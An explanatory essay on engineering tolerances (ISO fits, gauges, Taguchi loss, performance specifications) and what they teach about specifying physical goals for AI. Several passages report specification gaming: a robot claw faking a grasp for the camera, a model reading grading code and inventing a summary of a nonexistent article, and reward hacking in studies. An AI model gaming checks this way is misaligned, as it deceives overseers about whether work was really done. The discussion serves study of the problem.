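# What engineering tolerance specification teaches about stating physical goals for AI

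## How engineers state a size, and what a physical goal for AI adds

In engineering, a tolerance is the total amount by which a written requirement allows a characteristic of a manufactured thing to vary, such as the diameter of a shaft or the weight of a casting. Engineers state tolerances because every manufacturing process varies from one piece to the next, and because a maker who knows only the ideal size cannot tell which errors matter. Over about two centuries, engineers have developed ways to specify how exact a physical result must be and how to check it. People who give physical tasks to AI systems now face much the same questions, and they can learn from manufacturing's long record of which requirements worked and which did not.

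### A shaft in a hole

A designer needs a steel shaft that turns freely in a hole, both about 30 mm across. No lathe makes a shaft of exactly 30 mm, and no instrument could confirm that a shaft was exactly that size. The designer therefore writes a nominal value and two specification limits on the drawing. The nominal value is the target size, 30 mm. The limits are the largest and smallest true values that the requirement permits, and the tolerance is the difference between them.

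Designers usually take the limits from a shared code. ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2010), the international standard for limits on sizes, lets a designer write "30 H8/f7" for a shaft and hole of this kind. The letters set the position of each range of permitted sizes relative to 30 mm, and the numbers set its width. The limits below are worked out from the full tables in Standards Malaysia's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2011), an identical national edition.

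| | Smallest (mm) | Largest (mm) | Difference (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hole | 30.000 | 30.033 | 0.033 |
| Shaft | 29.959 | 29.980 | 0.021 |
| Clearance between them | 0.020 | 0.074 | 0.054 |

Clearance is the gap between two parts, here the size of the hole minus the size of the shaft. People often confuse it with tolerance, which applies to a single part. The tightest pair the drawing allows is the smallest hole with the largest shaft, 30.000 − 29.980 = 0.020 mm. The loosest is the largest hole with the smallest shaft, 30.033 − 29.959 = 0.074 mm. Any permitted shaft in any permitted hole leaves a gap within this range, even if the two makers have never communicated. The width of the range, 0.054 mm, is the sum of the two tolerances, so a designer who wants a more uniform fit has to tighten at least one of them.

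The nominal value is a poor instruction on its own. A shaft of exactly 30.000 mm, the size given in the drawing's code, is 0.020 mm too large and fails. A maker who aimed for 30 mm and came as close as possible would produce only scrap.

In principle, the limits come from what the parts have to do. Standards Malaysia gives an example of a 40 mm hole and shaft for which the calculated limits on the gap are 0.024 and 0.092 mm. The designer has 0.068 mm of variation to share between the two parts, and picks standard tolerances of 0.039 mm for the hole and 0.025 mm for the shaft, which total 0.064 mm. The resulting gap ranges from 0.025 to 0.089 mm, slightly narrower than the calculation allowed. Under the standard, whoever is responsible for the function of the parts decides whether the difference is tolerable.

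A functional requirement states what the finished thing must do. If the shaft drives a pump, the requirement might be that the pump runs for 2,000 hours without leaking. Conformity is narrower and means only that the part meets the written requirement. A bent shaft can measure 29.970 mm across at every point along its length, so it conforms to the two limits but will not go into the hole. ISO warns that in many cases limits on diameter do not control the function of a fit well enough, and that the designer may need to add requirements on form and surface texture. A gap that is wide enough when the machine is cold may also close when it is hot.

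Conformity is also hard to judge because nobody observes the true size. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide that the International Organization of Legal Metrology republished from a joint committee of measurement bodies, illustrates this with a steel block and a micrometer. An inspector infers the block's length from the micrometer reading, allowing for effects such as thermal expansion. Measurement uncertainty is the spread of true values that are plausible given a measured result; engineers write it as u when they give it as a standard deviation. Suppose the micrometer reads 29.979 mm for the shaft and u is 0.001 mm. True sizes from about 29.977 to 29.981 mm (two standard deviations either way) are then plausible, and some of them exceed the limit of 29.980 mm. The inspector may pass a bad shaft or, with a reading just over the limit, reject a good one, so a decision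 rule agreed beforehand settles how to treat such readings.

### Parts made by strangers

A person who makes both parts doesn't need this apparatus. A fitter with the hole on the bench can file the shaft until it turns, judging the gap by feel. The apparatus becomes necessary when the shaft comes from one shop and the hole from another, or when a soldier in the field needs a new part for an old rifle.

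*Principles of Interchangeable Manufacturing* (1921), by Earle Buckingham, an engineer at the machine-tool firm Pratt & Whitney, is the classic American account of the alternative. It defines interchangeable manufacturing as machining parts within such limits that workers can assemble them "without fitting or further machining". ISO traces limits to the same need, to the inherent inaccuracy of manufacturing methods, and to the discovery that most features of most parts don't need an exact size. Limits record how much error the product can tolerate, so they would have been of little use if most features had needed an exact size.

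Firearms were an early use of interchangeable parts. Thomas Jefferson saw armory work in France and wrote home urgently about such parts, according to the American Precision Museum's *Tool of the Month*, which credits Robbins & Lawrence with some of the first rifles to have them made by machine. The museum adds that the firm's parts were not very accurate at first, and that gauging then was very far from modern practice. Major William Anderson Thornton, a US Army arms inspector, checked each part of the Harpers Ferry Model 1841 rifle with his own set of gauges, which Google Arts & Culture displays. By the First World War, the system of limits had spread well beyond armories, and Hamilton (1918), in the preface to a handbook on gauges, described a complete revolution in how the mechanical industries inspected their work.

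The characteristic tool of that system is a pair of gauges, "go" and "not go". For the 30 mm hole, the inspector has two hard steel plugs. The "go" plug is 30.000 mm across and must enter, which shows that the hole is not too small. The "not go" plug is 30.033 mm across and must stay out, which shows that the hole is not too large. The inspector checks the shaft in the same way, using two fixed gaps of 29.980 and 29.959 mm. The inspector learns whether the part passes but not its size, and doesn't need to be skilled in measurement or know what the part is for. This made the method cheap enough to use on thousands of parts. It also means that nobody at the inspection bench will notice a fault the gauges don't test for.

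### The same task in the hands of an AI system

Now suppose the maker is a robot, or a workshop that an AI system runs. A person describes a physical result and supplies an acceptance criterion, the test and threshold they will use to judge whether the work is done. The task may be as ordinary as boring the 30 mm hole or as exotic as the strawberry task from AI safety writing, which is to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells. Either way, the person is in the designer's position, writing for a maker who may see little besides the requirement.

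An oval hole can pass both plug tests and still be too wide. Suppose it measures 30.010 mm across one way and 30.060 mm across the other. The "go" plug enters and the narrow direction stops the "not go" plug, but the wide direction exceeds the limit by 0.027 mm, so a shaft in the hole may knock. If a worn machine made the hole, this is bad luck, but if the maker was looking for the cheapest hole that passes both tests, and that happened to be an oval one, it is specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated criterion while defeating its purpose.

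AI researchers have met the problem mostly in software and simulation. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes three specifications that a designer may confuse, using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants, including that the robot breaks neither the mug nor anything else. The design specification is the formula built into the robot, perhaps a reward for keeping its distance from objects and a penalty for slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. In the workshop, the drawing with its limits corresponds to the design specification, and the delivered part corresponds to the revealed one. The functional requirement is closer to the ideal specification but not identical to it, because someone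 has to write it and may leave something out.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the original researchers' account of an experiment in which people watched a robot claw on a screen, from a single viewpoint, and judged whether it had grasped an object. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The weakness was in the inspection, so they did not have to restate the goal, which was already clear.

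Animals and people also game specifications. Rudner and Toner mention a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish for bringing trash to its handler, and began hoarding trash and tearing off small pieces to hand in one at a time. Contractors and factory workers have been known to do the equivalent, and army inspectors presumably carried gauges partly because they doubted the workers as well as the machines. So a capable AI system differs from a machinist in degree, but the difference may be large in two respects.

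One is the breadth of the search. A machinist tries the handful of methods that the trade teaches. A learning system may try millions of variations and keep whichever scores best, whether or not it looks like proper work. This can lead to better methods. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played its famous Move 37 in 2016, onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake, because players learn to make that kind of move on the third or fourth line of the board and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Dharna and colleagues deliberately place that move and the claw in the same collection, because the same kind of search finds both better methods and gaps in the test. A buyer who forbids every unfamiliar method to keep the system from exploiting those gaps also gives up the better methods.

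Language models now game specifications in this way without anyone training them on the particular task. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users did not intend. In one, the model must complete a batch of written tasks, but the file describing one task is empty, and the model has information showing that the grading code checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. Every frontier model in the study gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Across four pairs of open models, the version with reinforcement learning for reasoning did so 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor. More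 reasoning effort at the time of use raised the rate only weakly, and an explicit instruction not to exploit the flaw lowered it, but not to zero.

It is less clear how far these results apply to physical work. All eight settings are tasks on a screen, and newer models have since replaced those in the study. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise found that frontier models, without being trained to do so, earned high visible scores in simple text-based worlds while failing hidden safety objectives, but those worlds are even less like physical work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examined two well-known earlier studies of such behavior and concluded that neither shows how readily it would arise in realistic use, without the experimenters' special training or prompting. There is good evidence that capable models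 sometimes exploit a weak test, but it does not yet give a rate that anyone could apply to a workshop.

The other respect is what the drawing leaves out. Buckingham observed that production raises an almost infinite number of petty questions, of which designers can foresee only a few. Experienced people answer the rest from habit. They know, for instance, that a dimension without a tolerance does not require a perfect size. According to Buckingham, either other dimensions already control the feature or the feature hardly matters. They also take the sharp edge off a bore, and they call the designer when a number looks like a misprint. An AI system may lack these habits, or may have read about them without applying them. The invented summary suggests this, since a clerk who found the file empty would probably have asked for it. Still, the habits were never as uniform as the comparison implies.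 Buckingham wrote his treatise after four years of visits to wartime munitions plants, where the lack of a common way to interpret drawings and tolerances had caused enough trouble to justify one.

People disagree about what to write for such a maker. One view is that the written requirement should include every limit, default and method of measurement, so that nothing depends on habit. Another is that it should state the function and the loss caused by each departure from it, and leave the maker free to choose the sizes. A third is that no written requirement is ever complete, so whoever carries it out must use judgement to fill the gaps, keeping its purpose in mind.

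## The view that the requirement should be written out completely

People who want every limit, default and method of measurement in writing argue that whoever makes or measures the part must otherwise decide what the requirement means. That decision falls to a machinist, an inspector or an AI system, who may know little about what the part is for, and often nobody records the choice. The designer could have settled the matter in a line. On this view, a requirement is complete when the text alone would settle a disagreement about a part between two competent strangers.

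### One number, several diameters

If a drawing gives the diameter of a shaft as 30 ± 0.1 mm, the limits are 29.9 and 30.1 mm. A perfect cylinder has only one diameter to compare with these limits, but a real shaft has several. Its cross-section might have three slight lobes, each rising 0.04 mm above a circle 30.05 mm in diameter, with a hollow of the same depth opposite each lobe. A micrometer, which measures between two opposite points, would then read 30.05 mm in every direction, which is within the limits. But a ring must clear all three lobes to slide over the shaft, so it would have to be at least 30.13 mm across, which is above the upper limit.

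| What "diameter" means | Value on this shaft (mm) | Within 29.9 to 30.1 mm? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two opposite points | 30.05 | Yes |
| Circle that fits the outline best on average | 30.05 | Yes |
| Largest circle that fits inside the outline | 29.97 | Yes |
| Smallest circle that encloses the outline | 30.13 | No |

ISO 17450-2 (2012), the international standard on the vocabulary of specification, lists all four among the possible meanings of the word. To choose between them, a designer needs a specification operator, an ordered set of operations that turns an imperfect surface into a number. For a shaft marked "30 h7", the inspector separates the real surface from the rest of the part and fits an ideal cylinder to it by least squares. The inspector then draws lines through the cylinder's axis, at right angles to it, and measures the distance between the two points where each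 line meets the real surface. The largest distance must not exceed the upper limit, and the smallest must not fall below the lower limit.

An operator is complete if it defines every operation fully and puts them in order. An engineer who works to ISO's rules can therefore tell whether the lobed shaft passes. By default, a bare "30 ± 0.1" on a shaft means the two-point distance, so the shaft passes. If the designer adds the symbol for an envelope requirement, the smallest enclosing cylinder is checked as well, and the shaft fails. The engineer must still know which default applies, because a country, a company or the drawing itself may set a different one.

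Even ISO's defaults do not cover every feature. The standard's example of an incomplete operator is a step of 30 ± 0.1 mm, the height from one flat face to another. Real faces are never quite flat, and the requirement does not state which ideal planes to fit to them. If the high points of the upper face stand 0.06 mm above its average level, an inspector who rests a flat plate on them may read 30.14 mm and reject the part, while a colleague who averages many points reads 30.08 mm and passes it. Neither has made a mistake. An AI system that inspected its own work could use whichever method gave a pass without breaking any written rule.

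A complete requirement can be short on the page. The marking "Ra 1,5", a limit on surface roughness, stands for a procedure that includes the length of surface to sample, the spacing of the points and the filter that separates roughness from waviness. The drawing includes this procedure by reference. ISO 8015 (2011) contains the ground rules for this family of standards. Under these rules, a designer who uses any part of the system invokes all of it, including the reference temperature, unless the drawing indicates otherwise. Engineers relied on these ground rules before the 2011 edition put them in writing.

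A complete operator can still describe the wrong thing. ISO 17450-2 describes a functional operator, an idealised test that would correlate perfectly with the part's function. The standard's own example is the pump shaft running for 2,000 hours without leaking. Usually nobody can write such an operator as a series of defined steps, and it serves only for comparison. The lobed shaft passes under ISO's default reading but may still wear out its seal. A designer who knows that lobes damage seals will add a limit on roundness, but one who doesn't could specify the diameter unambiguously and still end up with a pump that leaks.

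Writing a requirement out more fully removes disagreement about what it means, but brings it closer to the function only if the writer understands the function. The other two views have the same limitation, since a designer who doesn't know why seals leak can't state the cost of a lobe or explain to someone else why it matters.

### What a reader may assume about a limit

Even when everyone measures the same thing, a reader still has to know what the result means for the part. Under ISO 8015, the reader assumes that exhaustive investigation has established without uncertainty the functional limits, the values at which the part stops working. The reader also assumes that the limits on the drawing are the same as the functional limits, and that the part works fully within them and not at all outside them.

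This is false as a description of engineering. If it were true, the 30 mm pump shaft from the earlier example would work perfectly at its upper limit of 29.980 mm and not at all at 29.981 mm. ISO/TS 14253-4 (2010), a companion document on decision rules, describes how designers find functional limits in practice. They may take them from an earlier model, measure a finished part, proceed by trial and error, or collect examples that worked. Some then tighten the result by an arbitrary amount. The document also notes that most functions depend on only one limit. A shaft enters a hole if it is not too large, and its lower limit is there for some other reason, such as leakage or strength. An oversized shaft may therefore jam where an undersized one would only rattle.

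ISO labels each assumption "assumed for interpretation" rather than presenting it as fact. The assumptions are useful because they prevent arguments. A maker can't defend a shaft of 29.985 mm, which is outside the limits, by saying it would probably run, and a buyer can't refuse a conforming shaft of 29.975 mm because it feels tight. If conforming shafts leak, attention turns to the designer who set the limits.

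According to ISO/TS 14253-4, the ordinary decision rules may not be economically optimal where their assumptions are untrue, and for a workpiece only the designer can be expected to know whether those assumptions hold. Therefore, only the owner of the specification may change the rules. An AI system making the shaft, like a machinist, may recognize that nothing dramatic happens at 29.980 mm, but it has no authority to move the limit. Engineers who find the sudden drop from 100% to 0% too crude prefer to specify a loss that grows with the square of the deviation from the target.

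### A square zone and a round one

Writing a requirement out more fully does not always make it stricter. Suppose a plate needs a bolt hole 50 mm from its left edge and 40 mm from its lower edge, each ± 0.1 mm. The centre of the hole may lie anywhere in a square with sides of 0.2 mm. A hole centred at a corner of the square is off by 0.1 mm in both directions, which puts it √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141 mm from the target, but it is within tolerance. A hole that is 0.12 mm too far to the right and otherwise perfect is out of tolerance, although it is closer to the target.

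For a round bolt, usually only the hole's distance from its target matters, not the direction. If an error of 0.141 mm is tolerable at the corners of the square, it is tolerable in every direction, and the designer can replace the square with a circle of that radius. The circle's area is π × 0.141² = 0.063 mm², 57% more than the square's 0.2² = 0.040 mm², so the maker has more room for error while the worst case stays the same. If the hole must in fact be within 0.1 mm of the target in every direction, the square was too loose, because about 21% of its area (1 − π/4) lies farther away than that.

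The share of accepted holes normally rises by much less than 57%, because a decent machine puts most holes near the centre, which is inside both zones. The gain matters most for a machine that can barely hold the tolerance.

Geometric tolerancing is the drawing notation for zones like this one. The designer gives a symbol for position, the diameter of the zone (here 0.28 mm) and the datums, which are the surfaces the inspector measures from, in the order the inspector must use them. The order matters because the edges of a real plate do not meet at exactly 90 degrees, so an inspector who first sets the left edge firmly against a stop gets slightly different coordinates from one who starts with the lower edge. The plain ± version doesn't specify the order. But the notation helps only if the designer knows that the direction of the hole's error doesn't matter. A hole for a pin that guides a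 sliding part might need a narrow rectangular zone instead of a circular one.

### Limits on a movement

Drawings describe finished parts, but a robot must also meet requirements while it works, such as holding a part firmly without crushing it. Such requirements can be written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for limits on quantities that change over time. Users combine simple limits with "and", "or" and "not", and specify when they must hold with "always", "eventually" and "until", each over a stated interval.

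An STL requirement yields a verdict and also a score, called robustness, for the margin by which a signal meets or misses the requirement. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, gave an early treatment of such scores. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the usual rules. For a lower limit, the score is the value minus the limit. For an upper limit, it is the limit minus the value. "And" takes the smaller of two scores. A value y that must stay between two limits therefore scores

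min(upper − y, y − lower),

which inside the limits is the distance to the nearer one. With limits of 29.959 and 29.980 mm, a shaft of 29.975 mm scores min(0.005, 0.016) = 0.005, and a shaft of 29.983 mm scores −0.003.

"Always" takes the lowest score in the interval and "eventually" takes the highest. If a gripper must hold a part with a force between 8 and 12 newtons for five seconds, and the force drifts from 9 up to 11.7 newtons, the score for the whole grip is 0.3, the margin at 11.7 newtons. The robot can use this score to correct its grip before the force goes outside the limits. Limits of different kinds are harder to combine. A margin of 0.3 newtons and a margin of 0.02 mm have no natural common scale, but taking the smaller number treats the position as closer to its limit. Someone has to choose the scales, and a complete requirement has to include them.

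Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, tested the approach on robot arms. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, turns an instruction into a single STL formula. The system splits the formula into subtasks and includes the safety limits in each. A conventional controller then plans the movement to keep the robustness score high. When the arm breaks a requirement, a monitor reports which one, when and by how much, and the vision-language model plans again.

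Across 49 combinations of a simulated task and a constraint, the system finished the task without a violation 80% of the time. SmolVLA, a model that goes directly from images and instructions to movements, did so 14% of the time. That comparison overstates the benefit of the written specification, because the two systems also differ in how they plan and move. A test on a real tabletop was better because it compared the system with a similar planner that had no specification. The specification improved safe success in all four task categories, by up to 45 percentage points.

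The language model may use only conditions from a fixed library, such as "grasped" or "placed", so that every formula can be checked. A person who wants something outside the library has to wait for an engineer to add it. The formula may also misstate the instruction, in which case a controller that follows it exactly will score well even though it does the wrong thing.

### Long specifications for AI

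Some AI researchers want the same discipline for AI in general. In March 2021 Joshua Achiam, who became OpenAI's chief futurist in 2026 according to *Lessons from Joshua Achiam*, wrote that the field would succeed if it adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions. As *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* records, he wanted the work of finding hazards, ranking them and making the analysis legible to become the norm. In 2022 he complained that almost nobody working on the alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, was calling for a written specification. He pictured hundreds of pages that would set out, for each area of application, "specific behaviors and acceptable error tolerances". Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who disagrees with him, quotes the passage in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering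 for AGI safety?*

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents the most developed version of the idea. It proposes equipping an AI system with a safety specification, a mathematical description of acceptable effects, and a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives a bound on the probability that it fails to. Such a proof covers every case that the model contains, whereas the go and not-go gauges missed the oval hole.

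The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and a thousand steps, the bound is about 37%. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes a thousand steps in under two minutes, so a guarantee for a long job needs either an extremely accurate model or one that errs on the side of caution.

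"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from 0, for none, to 7, for one that encodes everything people might want in every context. Hand-written limits on a few tractable properties are at level 3, which is roughly where an engineering drawing would belong. According to the paper, writing such limits is routine for automatic controllers but becomes harder in more open settings. For example, people disagree about borderline cases of "harm", and identifying it depends on a great many facts about the world. Using a proxy that is easier to measure can lead to specification gaming, so more capable systems need more accurate specifications.

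One of their conditions is that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that the pressure to optimise ends. This gives the all-or-nothing reading of limits an unexpected merit. Under that reading, a shaft of 29.970 mm is finished, and its maker gains nothing by working on it further. A robustness score between two limits also gives optimisation an end point, because it peaks at the midpoint. But with only a lower limit, such as a minimum distance from people, the score keeps rising with distance, and a robot told only to maximise it would back away from its work.

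Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a programme along these lines, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies safety first. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so the programme no longer needed to train its own specialised models. It moved £18 million from that work to software tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity first.

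Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical advisor. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The thesis still lists industrial process control and robots among people as possible later applications, but the programme ends in 2027. The stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence. Nobody at ARIA reported that requirements for physical systems had proved impossible to write, so the change is not evidence against the idea, though it means there will be less evidence for it soon.

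The programme's lessons about proof still matter for a workshop. Dalrymple expects a proof checker to be much harder to game than a set of tests, because the AI system has to establish correctness for all cases. Ammann adds that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. This can take a lot of groundwork. In one of the programme's earlier projects, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before settling on uses for AI there.

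### A sensor, a bridge and an open-ended job

Byrnes worked from 2015 to 2021 as a physicist at an engineering research firm, where his colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a probe that flew through the Sun's corona. He admires their methods but doubts they carry over to AGI. His colleagues could write complete requirements because they knew exactly what each device was for. A sensor, for example, had to report a certain quantity at a set interval, with noise and drift within stated limits, as long as its surroundings also stayed within stated limits. Similarly, a bridge must not fall, or sway too far under a given load and wind.

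He then imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had invented one. An AI in that job would be valuable because it did things no one had thought to write down.

Achiam's supporters could reply that the specification only needs to list what the system must not do. Byrnes thinks a long list would fail because a system that obeys the letter of 300 pages of prohibitions will find the loopholes, while one that obeys the spirit needs only a single instruction not to do bad things.

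In a workshop, the point about the spirit doesn't hold. Even the most conscientious maker can't work out from good intentions that a hole must measure between 30.000 and 30.033 mm. The limits carry information about the shaft that will go into the hole, and a cooperative maker needs that information as much as a devious one does. The point about the letter has more force, but it applies unevenly. A limit on roundness rules out an oval hole, and engineers have names and symbols for most of the ways a bore can be wrong. No such catalogue exists for the ways a robot might bore the hole, such as taking the clamp that holds another job or running the machine until its bearings fail.

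The surroundings also matter. In the comments on the post, one reader suggests aiming for very high reliability on much narrower tasks. Byrnes compares this to engineering a car for a dry, warm indoor track when people will drive it fast in cold rain. The comparison seems fair for an AGI that runs a company, but less fair for many factory jobs, because a factory can create the conditions its machines are designed for. It bolts down the machine, fixes the part in a jig, controls the temperature and keeps people out. This work on the surroundings is much of what makes an industrial requirement complete, and a robot in someone's kitchen doesn't benefit from it.

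The examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* show the same divide. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a ranked set of formal rules for specified scenarios, and a smaller core set for a backup system to use when the car is outside those scenarios. For a household robot, their specification lists chores and requires that no harm comes to people and that the robot adapts to each person's needs. Most of that still has to be put in a form a verifier could check.

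Some concrete physical tasks are therefore like Byrnes's bridge, and others are more like his company. Boring a hole in a fixed plate is like the bridge, at least as far as the hole is concerned. The strawberry task sounds just as concrete, but to judge whether two strawberries are identical down to their cells, an inspector would need to know which features of which cells to compare, how closely, and at what moment, since living cells keep changing. Even if all of that were written down, the task would resemble the company more than the bridge, because the system would have to invent methods that do not yet exist, and nobody could list in advance the conditions it would work under or the things it might disturb.

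## The view that the requirement should state function and the cost of deviation

A maker who has only a pair of limits knows which parts will pass, but not what a poor part costs its user. Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese engineer whose work became known in the West in the early 1980s, wanted engineers to quantify that cost. Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues explain his case in *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering* with a resistor of 5 ± 0.1 ohms. A resistor of 5.099 ohms passes and one of 5.101 ohms fails, although the two would work the same in nearly every circuit. Inspection treats 5.000 and 5.099 ohms as equally good, even though that difference is about fifty times as large.

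Unlike ISO 8015, which makes an all-or-nothing assumption, Taguchi used a loss that grows smoothly with distance from the target. He defined loss as all the expense and harm a product causes society after it leaves the factory, including repairs, customers' wasted time and pollution.

### A loss in place of a limit

Let y be the value of the characteristic, m its target and L(y) the loss in dollars. Suppose that the loss is zero at the target and rises on both sides. A smooth curve has no slope at its lowest point, so close to the target the squared term is the first that matters:

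L(y) = k(y − m)²

To find k, the engineer needs one deviation whose cost is known. A specification limit is usually the best choice, because customer complaints give a company more information about parts at the limit than about other parts. If a part at a distance Δ from the target causes a loss of A dollars, then A = kΔ², so k = A/Δ². A loss of $0.30 at the resistor's limits gives k = 0.30/0.1² = $30 per square ohm. The resistor that just passed then causes a loss of 29.4 cents, and the one that just failed causes a loss of 30.6 cents.

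The same formula gives the average loss for a whole process. Let μ be the process mean and σ its standard deviation. Each deviation has two parts, y − m = (y − μ) + (μ − m). Squaring the sum gives the square of each part and a cross term, 2(y − μ)(μ − m), which averages to zero because y − μ does. What remains is

expected loss = k[σ² + (μ − m)²].

Suppose three machines make spacers with limits 0.1 mm on either side of the target, and a spacer at a limit costs its user $50. Then k = 50/0.1² = $5,000 per square millimetre.

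| Output of the machine | σ (mm) | Mean off target (mm) | Outside the limits | Expected loss per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly between the limits | 0.0577 | 0 | 0% | $16.67 |
| Normal distribution, centred | 0.0333 | 0 | 0.27% | $5.56 |
| Narrow normal distribution, off centre | 0.0100 | 0.06 | 0.003% | $18.50 |

The first machine's parts never fail inspection, yet they cost users three times as much as the second machine's parts, even if the second machine's owner ships the 0.27% that fail. The third machine has the highest loss but is the easiest to correct, because an operator can cut the loss to $0.50 by shifting the setting 0.06 mm. Taguchi and Don Clausing made the same point in a 1990 article, "Robust Quality". Cannella (2001) summarises it as saying that a company can correct a consistent error more easily than a scattered one, and that managers who aim only for zero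 defects may set wider tolerances than they need.

The engineer still sets limits in this scheme, but works them out from costs. If the factory can correct a spacer for $2, it should correct every spacer whose loss exceeds $2, meaning those more than √(2/5,000) = 0.02 mm from the target. The user's limit stays at 0.1 mm.

The weak point is A, because a wrong value can change what the factory buys, even though it doesn't change how the formula ranks the three machines. Replacing the first machine with the second saves 2A/9 per part, which is $11.11 if A is $50 and $3.33 if A is $15. If the second machine adds $5 to the cost of each part, it is worth buying only in the first case. Sources also define the constant differently. Maghsoodloo and colleagues derive it from society's losses at the limit, while Cannella's summary uses the factory's cost of meeting the target.

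Squaring the deviation is also a modelling choice, and Kros and Mastrangelo (1998) examined loss functions of other shapes. If an oversized shaft does more harm than an undersized one, for example, the loss curve should be steeper on the oversized side. Taguchi's statistical methods had a worse reception than his general idea. Course notes from West Virginia University describe his philosophy as sound but some of his experimental designs and analyses as needlessly complicated and inefficient.

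### Televisions and transmissions

The formula assumes that losses grow with the square of the deviation. Advocates usually argue that this holds for real products by telling two stories.

In the first case, Sony made the same television in Tokyo and San Diego, to the same limits on colour density. San Diego's sets were all within the limits but were spread across nearly the whole range. Tokyo's clustered around the target, though about 0.3% fell outside the limits. Customers preferred the Tokyo sets. Riemer (2002), who summarised the case for an accountancy course, adds that the Tokyo plant had lower warranty costs.

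The story illustrates the formula well, but it is thinly documented and is poor evidence for it. In *"Famous" Mythological(?) Studies*, Daniels (1999) asked an online group whether such stories were true, and a consultant named Jay Warner replied that this one was. He had traced it through a 1985 book on Taguchi's methods to the Asahi newspaper of 17 April 1979, but had never found the article. His version puts San Diego's loss at about twelve times Tokyo's, but the two distributions he describes would give a ratio of about three if both were centred on the target. He also thought the characteristic was really colour resolution, since viewers could hardly see the difference in density unless two sets stood side by side.

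The second story is better documented, because Ford itself made a video about it. Accendo Reliability, citing "Robust Quality", reports that plants in the United States and Japan built transmissions to the same plans, and that the Japanese plants had lower scrap, rework and warranty costs. Course notes from the University of Waterloo list the video's diagrams, which cover repair frequencies, the surface finish of valves and the share of the tolerance that the parts used.

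Warner found more detail in a 1988 textbook by Phillip Ross, which cites Ford. Mazda's standard deviation was about half of Ford's, so Taguchi's formula gives Mazda a quarter of Ford's loss if both processes are centred. Mazda had paid for a more expensive grinder and recovered the money through fewer warranty claims. Ford's Batavia plant then improved and passed Mazda's level in the first quarter of 1987.

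That improvement is stronger evidence than the original comparison, since two plants on different continents differ in much besides the spread of their parts. But a plant trying to catch up with a rival probably changes several things at once. A direct test would follow individual transmissions and check whether those with parts near the limits needed more repairs. None of these retellings of either story includes such a test. The evidence makes it plausible that variation within the limits costs money, but it doesn't show that the cost grows with the square of the deviation.

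### Buying what a thing does

Taguchi's loss is still calculated from a dimension that a designer has chosen. A performance specification contains only functional requirements and leaves the dimensions, materials and method to the maker. If the pump has to run for 2,000 hours without leaking, the maker decides whether to meet that requirement with a rounder shaft or a softer seal.

The US Department of Defense adopted this view as policy on 29 June 1994, when Defense Secretary William Perry issued the memorandum *Specifications & Standards*. Perry wanted lower costs and access to commercial technology. His order required performance specifications for new systems and major upgrades. Where a performance specification was impracticable, buyers had to use a non-government standard. They could use a military specification only as a last resort, and only with a waiver. The government would control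 the functional requirements and leave control of the detailed design to contractors.

Perry also cut the chains of reference that a fully written-out requirement depends on. In production contracts, the specifications named in the contract and the documents that its product specifications cited directly were binding, and anything further down the chain became guidance.

There were two exceptions. Buyers needed no waiver to reorder items already in the inventory. A replacement part has to fit existing equipment, so its dimensions are part of its function. The head of naval nuclear propulsion also kept the power to choose the specifications for reactors. With a reactor, the buyer can't reasonably wait to find out whether the contractor's own method works.

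A later edition of the Department of Defense's *Performance Specification Guide* points out that the preference for performance specifications was older than the memorandum. *Acquisition Reform* (1994), a report to Congress, found that the department had been trying to reduce its reliance on military specifications for more than 20 years, with only modest success. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) reported a forecast that the new effort would save nearly $1 billion a year. Many readers took the memorandum as an order to abolish military standards, according to the National Academies, although its text kept them available.

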